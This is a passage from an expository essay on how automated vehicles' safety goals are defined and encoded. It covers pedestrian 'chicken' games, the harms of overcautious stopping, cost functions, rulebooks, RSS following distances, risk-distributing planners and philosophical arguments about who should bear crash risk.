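Koopman and Widen also point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require developers to add up the risks from separate hazards. If a vehicle has 1,000 independent hazards and each causes one serious crash per billion kilometres, the vehicle will have a serious crash every million kilometres on average. A developer who checked the hazards one at a time might find each acceptable. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

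Another common criterion is "positive risk balance", which broadly means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. This requires much less than maximal safety, since a vehicle could satisfy it while causing many crashes that slower driving would have prevented. It is also hard to test, because researchers need a fair comparison with human drivers on the same roads and in the same conditions.

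A numerical target would make the standard clearer. Kröger's *How safe should automated vehicles be?* proposes one for Switzerland as a basis for discussion. *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2021) argues that defining and measuring safety deserves priority over the ethics of unavoidable crashes. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed consistently put safety first, but they also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance, so their position is less strict than maximal safety.

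### The pedestrian's game of chicken

People may behave differently around a vehicle they know will always give way. Adam Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* compares a street crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually wait today, even where they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. They would have little reason to wait for a car that is always attentive and yields. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing this to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

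In Millard-Ball's game, each side does best when the other gives way, and both do worst in a collision. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign their own payoffs to a similar game between a vehicle and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The table shows the payoffs when a person is driving, with the cyclist's payoff listed first. It omits the option to dismount and walk across, which the cyclist does not use in equilibrium.

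| | Driver keeps going | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist waits | 8, 15 | 6, 1 |
| Cyclist rides across | −500, −200 | 20, 7 |

If the driver keeps going with probability *g*, the cyclist does equally well by waiting or riding across when:

8*g* + 6(1 − *g*) = −500*g* + 20(1 − *g*)

This gives *g* = 14/522, or about 2.7%. The cyclist should ride across only if the driver is less likely than that to keep going. In the mixed equilibrium, where both sides choose at random and neither can gain by changing its own odds, the driver keeps going 2.7% of the time and the cyclist rides across about 6% of the time. They collide in about one encounter in 590. That rate is far too high to be realistic and reflects the payoffs that Michieli and Badia chose.

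In their model, an automated vehicle does best by stopping, whatever the cyclist does. The cyclist knows this, so *g* is zero and riding across is always the better choice. In their simulations, people therefore cross more boldly but collide less often as the share of automated vehicles rises. Slower vehicles have more collisions, because people take more chances in front of them, but a smaller share of those collisions are fatal.

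Real people may not behave as these equilibria predict. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports an experiment in which 32 pairs of people used linked driving and pedestrian simulators. Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best response to the other. A model that allowed for human psychology cut the prediction error by about two-thirds or more compared with a baseline. But all the drivers were human, so the experiment did not test how people treat a car that always yields.

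In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's software divided both paths into squares and treated each step as a new game of chicken, in which either side could move slowly or fast. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but there was always some chance that it would not yield. Soni and Fox consider this threat necessary because a vehicle that yields to everyone may hardly move at all, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem".

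The volunteers also became more likely to yield as they approached the vehicle, much as the model predicted. They went first in 57% of the contested situations. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary streets, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The vehicle was also limited to 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match it. They behaved as if a conflict with the vehicle were only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers trusted the safety operator on board to prevent a collision, or were mainly protecting their personal space.

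The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they were deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without an operator there to stop the vehicle. This supports Millard-Ball's prediction, but three incidents are weak evidence, and the experiment did not compare this vehicle with one that always yielded.

A defender of maximal safety can reply that the problem affects the other goals too. A vehicle that obeys the law must also brake for someone who steps out illegally, and a harm-minimising vehicle will nearly always do so. To remove the pedestrian's advantage completely, a developer would have to program the vehicle with some chance of not stopping for someone it could have avoided. Soni and Fox think a smaller threat may be enough, such as moving uncomfortably close. A vehicle could do this by creeping forward at walking pace, with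 little risk of serious injury, but a strict ban on any avoidable risk of collision would rule it out.

Governments could also change the incentives of pedestrians and cyclists. In another version of the game, Michieli and Badia give vehicles priority and fine anyone who crosses out of turn. Riding in front of an automated vehicle that would stop is then worth 5 to the cyclist and waiting is worth 15, so the cyclist waits. This result depends on their assumption that the fine is certain. Millard-Ball also considers fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, which would keep traffic moving but make streets worse for walking.

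Slower traffic may be a benefit. Millard-Ball told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that self-driving cars would still be viable in cities, but slower, and that walking would become more attractive. He thinks planners could use the change to create streets designed for pedestrians, with cars dropping passengers off at the edge of busy districts. This would work less well for people who cannot walk the remaining distance.

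### When caution causes harm

Vehicles that brake unexpectedly may be hit from behind, and Goodall's comparison of rear-end crashes suggests that this is a real problem. Koopman and Widen include "phantom" braking, or braking for a hazard that does not exist, among the risks that automated vehicles impose on others.

A rear-end crash is a collision, so a vehicle built for maximal safety should try to prevent it. If braking hard in traffic carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash from behind, and an object detected by the sensors has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, braking hard makes a collision more likely. The vehicle should instead keep going or slow down gently, which is easier if it has left a wide gap. Constant hard braking is therefore poor defensive driving, but avoiding it requires accurate estimates of both risks.

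Stopping can also be dangerous. When an automated vehicle cannot or should not go on, it brings itself to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. This reduces its own risk of a crash but may block the road. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively linked any of these cases to an injury, but the robotaxis delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies. In another incident, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded several robotaxis on a street some distance away.

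Moving to a safer place can be worse than staying put. In San Francisco in 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

Defenders can answer these cases with better rules for stopping, such as requiring a vehicle that has hit someone to stay still until it has located that person. Koopman and Widen suggest that vehicles should leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its sirens on is nearby, whatever collision risk their software estimates, and avoid roads where another robotaxi is already stuck. But delaying an ambulance is not a collision, so to count the patient's death, defenders have to extend the goal from preventing collisions to preventing harm more generally, which brings it closer to harm minimisation.

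Passengers may also go back to driving themselves if automated cars are very cautious. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as one of Millard-Ball's three possible futures, in which the time lost in a slow automated car outweighs the convenience of being a passenger. Suppose human drivers cause six deaths per billion kilometres, ordinary automated cars three, and very cautious ones two. The very cautious cars would cause the fewest deaths if everyone used them, but if more than a quarter of passengers went back to driving because those cars were slow, total deaths would be higher than if everyone used ordinary automated cars.

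The effect of a robotaxi's caution depends on how people would otherwise travel. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis could attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than human-driven cars. A slower robotaxi would attract fewer of them, so in a city with good trains and buses its caution could save lives. Where the alternative is a private car, defenders of maximal safety can propose making that car safer too. In 1999, Tingvall and Haworth recommended fitting ordinary cars with speed limiters and alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine. Speed limiters would also reduce the time people could save by driving themselves.

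## How the goals are written into driving software

A motion planner compares possible trajectories several times a second, so developers have to express each goal as something it can calculate. They can use costs, which are numbers the planner minimises, or constraints, which are limits it must stay within. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare these tools with two traditions in ethics. Minimising a cost resembles consequentialism, because a good result on one count can outweigh a bad result on another. A constraint resembles a duty, because no benefit justifies breaking it.

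### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton start with a cost function for steering along a path:

*J* = *C₁* Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C₂* Σ |*δ*(*j*+1) − *δ*(*j*)|

Here *e*(*i*) is the vehicle's distance from the desired path at moment *i*, and *δ* is the steering angle. The weights *C₁* and *C₂* set how much each part counts. If the developer raises *C₂*, the vehicle steers more gently but drifts further from the path, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

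Developers can add terms for comfort, delay or distance from pedestrians. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on passenger comfort, and an automated ambulance might leave more room around other people.

Collisions are harder to handle with weights. A developer could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of a sharp turn of the wheel, but such extreme weights can make the calculation unstable and produce erratic commands. Gerdes and Thornton therefore prefer to make avoiding collisions a constraint. The planner must then choose a collision-free trajectory whenever one exists, however abrupt the steering.

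### The blocked lane

Constraints also cause trouble when developers apply them to traffic rules. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. The car could stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. When both edges of the lane were hard constraints, which the planner may never break, the car stopped and stayed there. It obeyed every rule but added to the obstruction for the traffic behind it.

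A soft constraint lets the planner break a rule but adds a large penalty to any plan that does. Suppose a van has parked in the lane beside a solid centre line, and the planner adds up three penalties, with values invented for this example: 1 for each second of delay, 100 for crossing the line, and 1,000,000 times the probability of a collision.

- Waiting five minutes for the van to leave costs 300.
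- Passing it when the oncoming lane is visibly empty costs 5 for the delay, 100 for the line and 10 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, or 115 in all.
- Passing it just before a blind bend, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, costs 1,105.

The car therefore passes the van on the open road and waits at the bend. But a planner that looks only ten seconds ahead would count at most ten seconds of waiting, a penalty of 10, so it would never cross the line. It needs another part of the software to estimate how long the van will stay.

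Soft constraints also let the planner choose a trajectory when none satisfies every constraint, as when a pedestrian steps out too close for the vehicle to stop in its lane. The planner breaks the constraint with the lowest penalty, whereas hard constraints alone would leave the calculation with no solution. Gerdes and Thornton would give the highest penalty to hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, followed by hitting another vehicle and then any other object. They rank collisions by what the vehicle would hit, not by the likely injuries, because a vehicle can usually tell a cyclist from a car but cannot predict how badly either collision would hurt someone. They accept that this ranking may sometimes lead to more harm overall.

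Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating traffic laws as costs that the software weighs against its other goals, since human drivers already weigh the rules against getting where they want to go. Gerdes took a stricter view in a later paper with D'Amato and others. Under its principles, a car could pass a van blocking its lane only if the law's wording allowed drivers to go round an obstruction.

### Rulebooks

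A rulebook is a ranked set of rules in which the higher rule applies whenever two conflict. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, they ranked ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above local customs such as taking turns to merge.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, sets out how a rulebook works:

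1. Each rule gives a trajectory a score of zero if the trajectory complies, and a higher score the more it violates the rule.
2. The developer ranks the rules. Two rules can also have equal rank, or be impossible to compare, as Wongpiromsarn suggests for the safety of property and the safety of animals.
3. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, A scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

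This works well when outcomes are certain, but the planner usually has only probabilities. Wongpiromsarn's extension therefore gives each rule a risk measure, such as the average violation or the worst possible one, and a threshold below which the planner ignores the risk. Without a threshold, the planner would choose almost entirely by the top rule. It would prefer a trajectory with a collision risk of 1.0 in a million to one with a risk of 1.1 in a million, even if the first took an hour longer.

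In Wongpiromsarn's example, a vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 98% chance that nobody will step out whatever the vehicle does, and a 0.1% chance that someone will step out regardless. There is a 0.9% chance that someone will cross if the vehicle slows at all, because they think it is yielding, and a 1% chance that someone will cross only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s².

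The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, with violations measured by the square of the impact speed. The next rule is to keep to the lane. Keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort come below that, with no ranking between the two. The table shows the four possible trajectories and how far each violates the rules.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Lane score | Traffic flow score | Comfort score |
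|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep going, but move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has the worst average collision score, at 0.01 × 175 = 1.75, compared with 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 for continuing. Slowing makes a collision slightly less severe but ten times as likely. The result depends on the invented probabilities, but it shows why a planner should account for how people will react to it.

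The winner depends on the risk measures and thresholds:

- If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the vehicle keeps going, because that breaks no other rule.
- If the developer accepts no chance of a collision and no departure from the lane, the vehicle brakes to a stop, because keeping to the lane outranks traffic flow and comfort.
- If the developer accepts no chance of a collision but tolerates a 1 m departure from the lane, the vehicle moves over.
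- If the developer looks only at the worst case and accepts an impact at 13.2 m/s (48 km/h) but not at 15 m/s, the vehicle slows gently, provided that it may not leave its lane.

The last of these settings would be hard to defend on a real street, where a pedestrian hit at 48 km/h has a substantial chance of dying. The others are more realistic, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in every case. None of the four rules covers a car close behind, which could make braking to a stop the wrong choice. Moving over can be dangerous too, as in the Romanian crash on which Wongpiromsarn based the example, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

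### A ranked planner in real time

Applying a strict ranking of rules can be slow, because the planner has to solve the problem for the top rule, hold that result fixed, and then repeat this for each rule below. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, instead solve the problem once, with much larger penalties for breaking higher-ranked rules. Their planner, developed mainly at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers. It squares the size of each violation and multiplies the result by 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on steering, speed and acceleration are hard constraints.

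This comes close to a strict ranking but does not guarantee one. For example, the planner's target distance from other road users is 3 m. At a single moment in the plan, intruding on that distance by about 2 mm adds a penalty of 10,000, while exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 m/s adds 25,000. The planner would therefore intrude by 2 mm to avoid speeding, although safety is in the higher tier. Such trades are harmless when they involve millimetres, but a developer who promised that safety always came first would be overstating what the software does.

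Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of 150 real traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded. It made a new plan ten times a second, typically in 28 milliseconds. The slowest plan took 5.7 seconds until the researchers set a time limit, which cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds.

The planner scored 93.6% for compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same penalty, the planner fell 0.91 percentage points short of the human driver, up from 0.04. Raising every penalty to the highest level did not help, so the better compliance came from ranking the tiers.

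The averages do not show that the planner did worse than the human driver at staying on the road surface and within the speed limit, mostly in the hardest scenes. Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in the planner. The simulator also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, whereas a real vehicle would have to apply the same ranking to what its sensors detected.

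The study also distinguished driving well from imitating the recorded human driver. Two of the 25 rules measured how closely the vehicle followed the human's path, so the human scored 100% by definition and the planner scored about 10 points less. A benchmark that counted these rules in its total score would penalise a planner for choosing a different but equally safe path.

### A safe following distance

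Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, uses fixed distances where other planners use weights. Its minimum gap behind another car is:

*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v_f*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
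- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the most the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.2 m while responding and 27.7 m while braking. The front car covers 12.1 m before it stops. The minimum gap is therefore 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 m.

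The gap is long because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up and then brakes gently while the front car brakes as hard as it can. If both braked equally hard and the rear car did not accelerate first, about 7 m would be enough. Whether the RSS gap is longer than the law requires, as D'Amato and colleagues hold, depends on the speed and the assumed values. Under a German rule of thumb, a sufficient gap in metres is half the speed in km/h. At 50 km/h this is 25 m, slightly more than the RSS gap, but at 100 km/h it is 50 m, while RSS requires 69 m under the same assumptions.

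RSS is designed so that a vehicle never causes a collision and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It is not meant to prevent every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. In mixed traffic, a vehicle can follow RSS perfectly and still be in a serious crash, for instance when another driver runs a red light at high speed.

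This makes RSS closer to the duty of care, which it is meant to express in mathematics, than to maximal safety. Mobileye chose the narrower aim partly because developers can prove that a planner meets it. The paper estimates that people would accept automated vehicles only if they caused about one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that rate by road testing would take about 30 billion miles, repeated after each change to the planning software. But a proof covers only the assumed values, so the gap may be too short if the front car hits a lorry and stops faster than *B* allows.

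### Three envelopes around the vehicle

D'Amato and colleagues also use distances, but with three boundaries, which they call envelopes. When another road user crosses one, the planner may take actions it could not take before. For a vehicle passing a cyclist, for example, the envelopes might extend 2.5 m, 1.5 m and 0.3 m to the side.

The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. If the cyclist drifts to within 2 m, the planner may have to brake or steer more sharply than passengers would like. A manufacturer can choose this distance to suit its brand.

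The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance that satisfies the vehicle's legal duty to the cyclist. It depends on the speed, the road surface, the traffic code and what people can reasonably expect of each other. If the cyclist comes within 1.2 m but the planner predicts no collision, the vehicle must restore the 1.5 m gap lawfully and within a reasonable time.

The collision envelope is close to the vehicle's body, with a small margin for sensor error. If the planner predicts that the cyclist will come within 0.3 m of the vehicle, it treats a collision as imminent, and Principle 1 may then allow the vehicle to cross a solid line. D'Amato and colleagues permit this only if the vehicle can then return to its lane or stop safely. Otherwise, a planner could avoid one collision by steering into another just beyond the few seconds it had planned.

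The requirements also oblige the planner to assume that a hazard is still there if the vehicle's perception fails while a collision is imminent. If the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had met this requirement, it would probably have stayed where it was instead of pulling over with the pedestrian underneath.

### Planners that distribute risk

Distances don't reflect who is at risk, so they are little use to a developer who wants to minimise harm or share risk fairly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed for this purpose. For each trajectory, it estimates every road user's risk, meaning their expected harm. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle, but it excludes age and gender.

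The planner first rejects trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. It then compares the rest using a cost that includes comfort, progress and four principles for distributing risk:

- Keep the average risk low.
- Keep the differences between people's risks small.
- Keep the worst possible injury as light as possible, however unlikely it is.
- Give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, though never none.

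An example with invented risks shows how the first two principles interact. One trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, for an average of 3 and a difference of 4. Another gives them risks of 4 and 3, for an average of 3.5 and a difference of 1. If both principles have equal weight, adding the average and the difference gives scores of 7 and 4.5, and the planner chooses the second trajectory because its score is lower. Its average risk is higher, but the two people share the risk more evenly.

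The same weights can also favour a trajectory that nobody would want. If a third trajectory gives both people a risk of 5, the average is 5 and the difference is 0, for a total of 5. The planner would rank it above the first trajectory, although it puts the passenger in more danger without helping the cyclist. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, developers can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of the average.

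In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that Geisslinger and colleagues calculate every risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. A driver with the vehicle in their blind spot knows much less about what it will do than the vehicle knows about the driver. A collision can also be much worse for one side than the other. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore estimates risk from both sides and can minimise its own risk (egoistic), other people's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

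In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall results, because it put the vehicle at much greater risk without consistently making others safer. At a T-junction, the vehicle turned in front of an approaching car under the egoistic setting, but waited under the other two.

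The results suggest that a vehicle can protect other people with a modest increase in risk to its passengers. But the other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, and the researchers set the uncertainty about each one's movements by hand. The percentages therefore describe estimated risk, and it is unclear how many injuries the collective setting would prevent on a real road.

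### Encoding legal exceptions

Developers who want the vehicle to obey the law need to include the law's exceptions as well as its rules. Many use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. For example, it can express the rule that a car facing a red light must stop before the junction. Some versions also measure how far the car is from breaking a rule, and a planner can use that measure to score possible manoeuvres.

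*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes a method that adds exceptions in layers. The base rule might be that a vehicle must not cross a solid line. An exception then allows it to cross with caution to get round a stalled vehicle. A simple version of the combined rule is:

□ (crosses line → (stalled vehicle ahead ∧ oncoming lane clear ∧ speed below 20 km/h))

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", and ∧ means "and". If the vehicle crosses the line, the software can record which exception applied, and an investigator can check it later.

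The formula also depends heavily on the developer's decisions. The law requires caution, and the developer has to translate that into a clear lane and a speed of 20 km/h. The vehicle can make only the exceptions the developer included, so under the formula above it would stay behind a fallen tree that blocked the lane. As Reed and colleagues argue about driving on the pavement, nobody can list every exception in advance. A rulebook handles unexpected cases better because the planner can break a low-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, but the planner may then break the law where no court would excuse it.

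### Whether a ranking settles the dispute

A rulebook can express any of the three goals. Ranking the traffic code highest produces legal compliance on the narrow reading, ranking total expected harm highest produces harm minimisation, and ranking the probability of any collision highest produces maximal safety. D'Amato and colleagues' principles would also fit, because they are already ranked. When a pedestrian steps out and a car is coming the other way, the choice of rulebook determines whether the vehicle swerves or brakes, and the mathematics does not favour either choice.

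A ranking therefore records somebody's answer to the dispute, and often only part of it. In Wongpiromsarn's example, any of the trajectories can come out best under the same order of rules, depending on the risk measures and thresholds. Those choices decide whether the vehicle drives past the pedestrians at full speed or stops. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and a developer could then add the risk measures and thresholds, but this would leave most of the dispute for the developer to settle.

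Writing the ranking down still has advantages. It rules out circular preferences, in which a planner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also forces the developer to give reasons. If another trajectory would have been better on one rule, the developer can point to a rule of at least comparable importance that favoured the one the vehicle took. Gerdes and Thornton hope that regulators and road users will be able to discuss priorities openly once developers state them as costs and constraints. People who have seen the weights will know what the vehicle is going to do, although this will not resolve their disagreements about harm minimisation.

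### Learned driving models

That openness is harder to achieve with end-to-end models, neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. Developers train many of them to imitate recorded driving. The models contain no written rule that avoiding a pedestrian matters more than not crossing a solid line. Their priorities depend on the training examples and on how the developers scored their performance, and nobody can read those priorities off the millions of weights. A model that imitates human drivers may also copy their bad habits.

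*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with written rules. A guard checks each command just before the vehicle carries it out. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the RSS distance without the acceleration term. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that does not, and the developer can trace the change to the rule that caused it.

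The researchers tested a leading model, TransFuser v6, with and without the guard on simulated routes containing rare hazards. On routes where the hazards looked unfamiliar, the guard raised the share that the vehicle completed successfully from 70.7% to 81.3%. The share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. But the vehicle drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and ran out of time more often. On familiar routes, the guard slightly reduced the success rate, from 93.3% to 92.3%.

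The guard adds some explicit goals to the model, but only as limits. It can block a dangerous command but cannot find a better path. When the model steered into the oncoming lane in one test, the guard could only stop the car. It would also fail in the earlier red-light scene, because the speed rule would block the acceleration needed to get the vehicle clear. In that respect it follows the narrow reading of the law.

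A language model might handle exceptions more flexibly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes an experimental system that looks up the local traffic law and uses a language model to interpret it for the planner, for instance when a school bus is flashing its lights. Such a system could adapt to a new country without anyone rewriting its rules. But language models can invent rules or misread exceptions, and developers cannot yet prove that a model has interpreted the law correctly.

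With learned models, much of the disagreement about goals becomes a disagreement about which training data and test scores to use. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' benchmark reports a driving score, which rewards progress and deducts points for both collisions and delays. The guard halved pedestrian collisions but improved that score by only 0.6%, because the extra delays cancelled out most of the gain. The researchers argue that a benchmark should never measure a cautious stop and a collision on the same scale. A developer who trained a model to maximise the driving score would be accepting its trade-off between collisions and delays, whether or not anyone had deliberately chosen it.

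## Should the person who broke the rule bear more of the risk?

A planner sometimes has to choose between endangering someone who broke a traffic rule and someone who did not. In the earlier scene with the parked cars, swerving cut the expected deaths from 0.05 to 0.008 but moved the remaining risk from a pedestrian who had stepped out illegally to two people who had done nothing wrong. A harm-minimising planner ignores who broke the rule, while Principle 0, from D'Amato and colleagues, forbids the swerve. Maximal safety gives little guidance when every option puts someone at risk.

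Philosophers disagree about whether the pedestrian's fault should affect the choice. Some would protect the third party for reasons unrelated to fault.

### Responsibility for the danger

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that fault should count. He accepts that a vehicle should normally minimise expected harm, ignoring harms too minor to compete with serious ones, but he thinks this changes when someone has lost the right not to be harmed. For example, a woman attacked by three robbers who are trying to kill her for her wallet may kill all three if nothing else will save her.

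Kauppinen calls people "liable" to a harm if, because of something they did, the harm would not wrong them. Liability differs from desert, since a person can be liable without deserving to suffer. Two invented cases show what creates it:

- **Reckless.** Three men racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking.
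- **Lost Runners.** Three marathon runners follow misleading signs onto an open road, believing with good reason that it is closed to traffic. A driver can avoid them only by steering into Ned, who is walking back to work.

Kauppinen thinks the truck driver in the first case must not steer towards Sven, because the three men created the danger by knowingly taking a risk and Sven did not. In the second case, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards Ned, because Ned and the three runners are all innocent and one death is better than three.

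For Kauppinen, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions:

- They were in a position to know that their action carried a real risk of creating it.
- They could have done something else at reasonable cost.
- They acted voluntarily.

The lost runners fail the first condition, and people who run into the road to escape a terrorist attack fail the second. Anyone who meets all three conditions is liable. Whoever controls the vehicle should normally shift risk from people who are not liable to people who are, ideally in proportion to their responsibility.

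Kauppinen defends this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an acceptable principle is one nobody could reasonably reject. The three men could easily have avoided creating the danger, so they have a weaker objection to bearing it than Sven has.

### Whether the passenger is liable too

The same reasoning has an unwelcome result for people who use automated vehicles. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained automated car leaves the road in freak circumstances and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or steer into a ravine with Jerry inside. The argument runs as follows:

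1. Even a careful user is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that may foreseeably put a non-liable person at serious risk, provided that the alternatives were not unreasonably costly.
2. Anyone with this minimal responsibility is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So a careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the risk materialises.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to traffic injuries.
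5. A third party who can direct an unavoidable risk towards either a liable or a non-liable person must choose the liable one, unless other moral considerations apply, such as a special obligation.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party in relation to the user and the sunbather.
7. So the programmer must make the vehicle direct the risk, or the larger share of it, towards the user by default.

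A human driver in Jerry's position might be entitled to put their own life first, but Kauppinen thinks a programmer has no such excuse. Since Jerry's liability is low, the car could also choose by a weighted lottery, with perhaps a four in five chance of going into the ravine and a one in five chance of hitting Janey.

The most doubtful premise is that a careful user is responsible at all. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, and compares users to managers, who share responsibility for the work of their staff.

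That comparison suits someone who owns and maintains a car better than someone who hails a robotaxi. The robotaxi company chooses the driving policy, and the passenger has about as much control as a bus passenger. If knowing that vehicles sometimes crash is enough to make someone liable, a person who orders a parcel may be liable if the delivery van crashes.

The argument also does not settle the common case in which a pedestrian steps out carelessly. The pedestrian and the passenger are then both liable to some degree, and dividing the risk between them requires a measure of responsibility, which Kauppinen does not provide.

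### People who are not involved

Hübner and White would limit harm minimisation to the people already involved in the impending crash, so a vehicle could not drive into a roadside café to save them. They offer two ways of deciding who is involved but do not choose between them.

One version is based on rights. Philippa Foot argued that the right not to be harmed outranks the right to be helped. A doctor may refuse one patient a huge dose of a scarce drug in order to save five others, but may not kill a patient and use his organs to save five. On this version, people are uninvolved if they would be unharmed if the vehicle took no action. The vehicle may not swerve into them, whether they are on the pavement or in the next lane.

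The other version is based on the strength of people's claims. In one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley cases, the five people on the main track are workmen who know the danger and are paid extra for it. The person on the side track is having a picnic there at the mayor's invitation and was guaranteed that it is safe. Thomson concludes that the mayor should not divert the trolley towards the picnicker. On this version, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe and had not accepted the risks of traffic.

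The two versions differ on how to treat the driver of an oncoming car. That driver would be unharmed if the vehicle stayed in its lane, so the rights version forbids the swerve. But the driver has chosen to take part in traffic, so the claims version may allow the vehicle to compare the harms. Hübner and White add that carelessness may weaken a person's claim, which would make the pedestrian's fault relevant again.

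The rights and claims versions also differ on Jerry and Janey. If the car takes no action, it hits Janey, so on the rights version she is involved and the car may not sacrifice Jerry. On the claims version, Janey is uninvolved because she had every reason to feel safe in a park. A developer who wanted to implement the distinction would therefore have to decide who counts as involved, which Hübner and White leave open.

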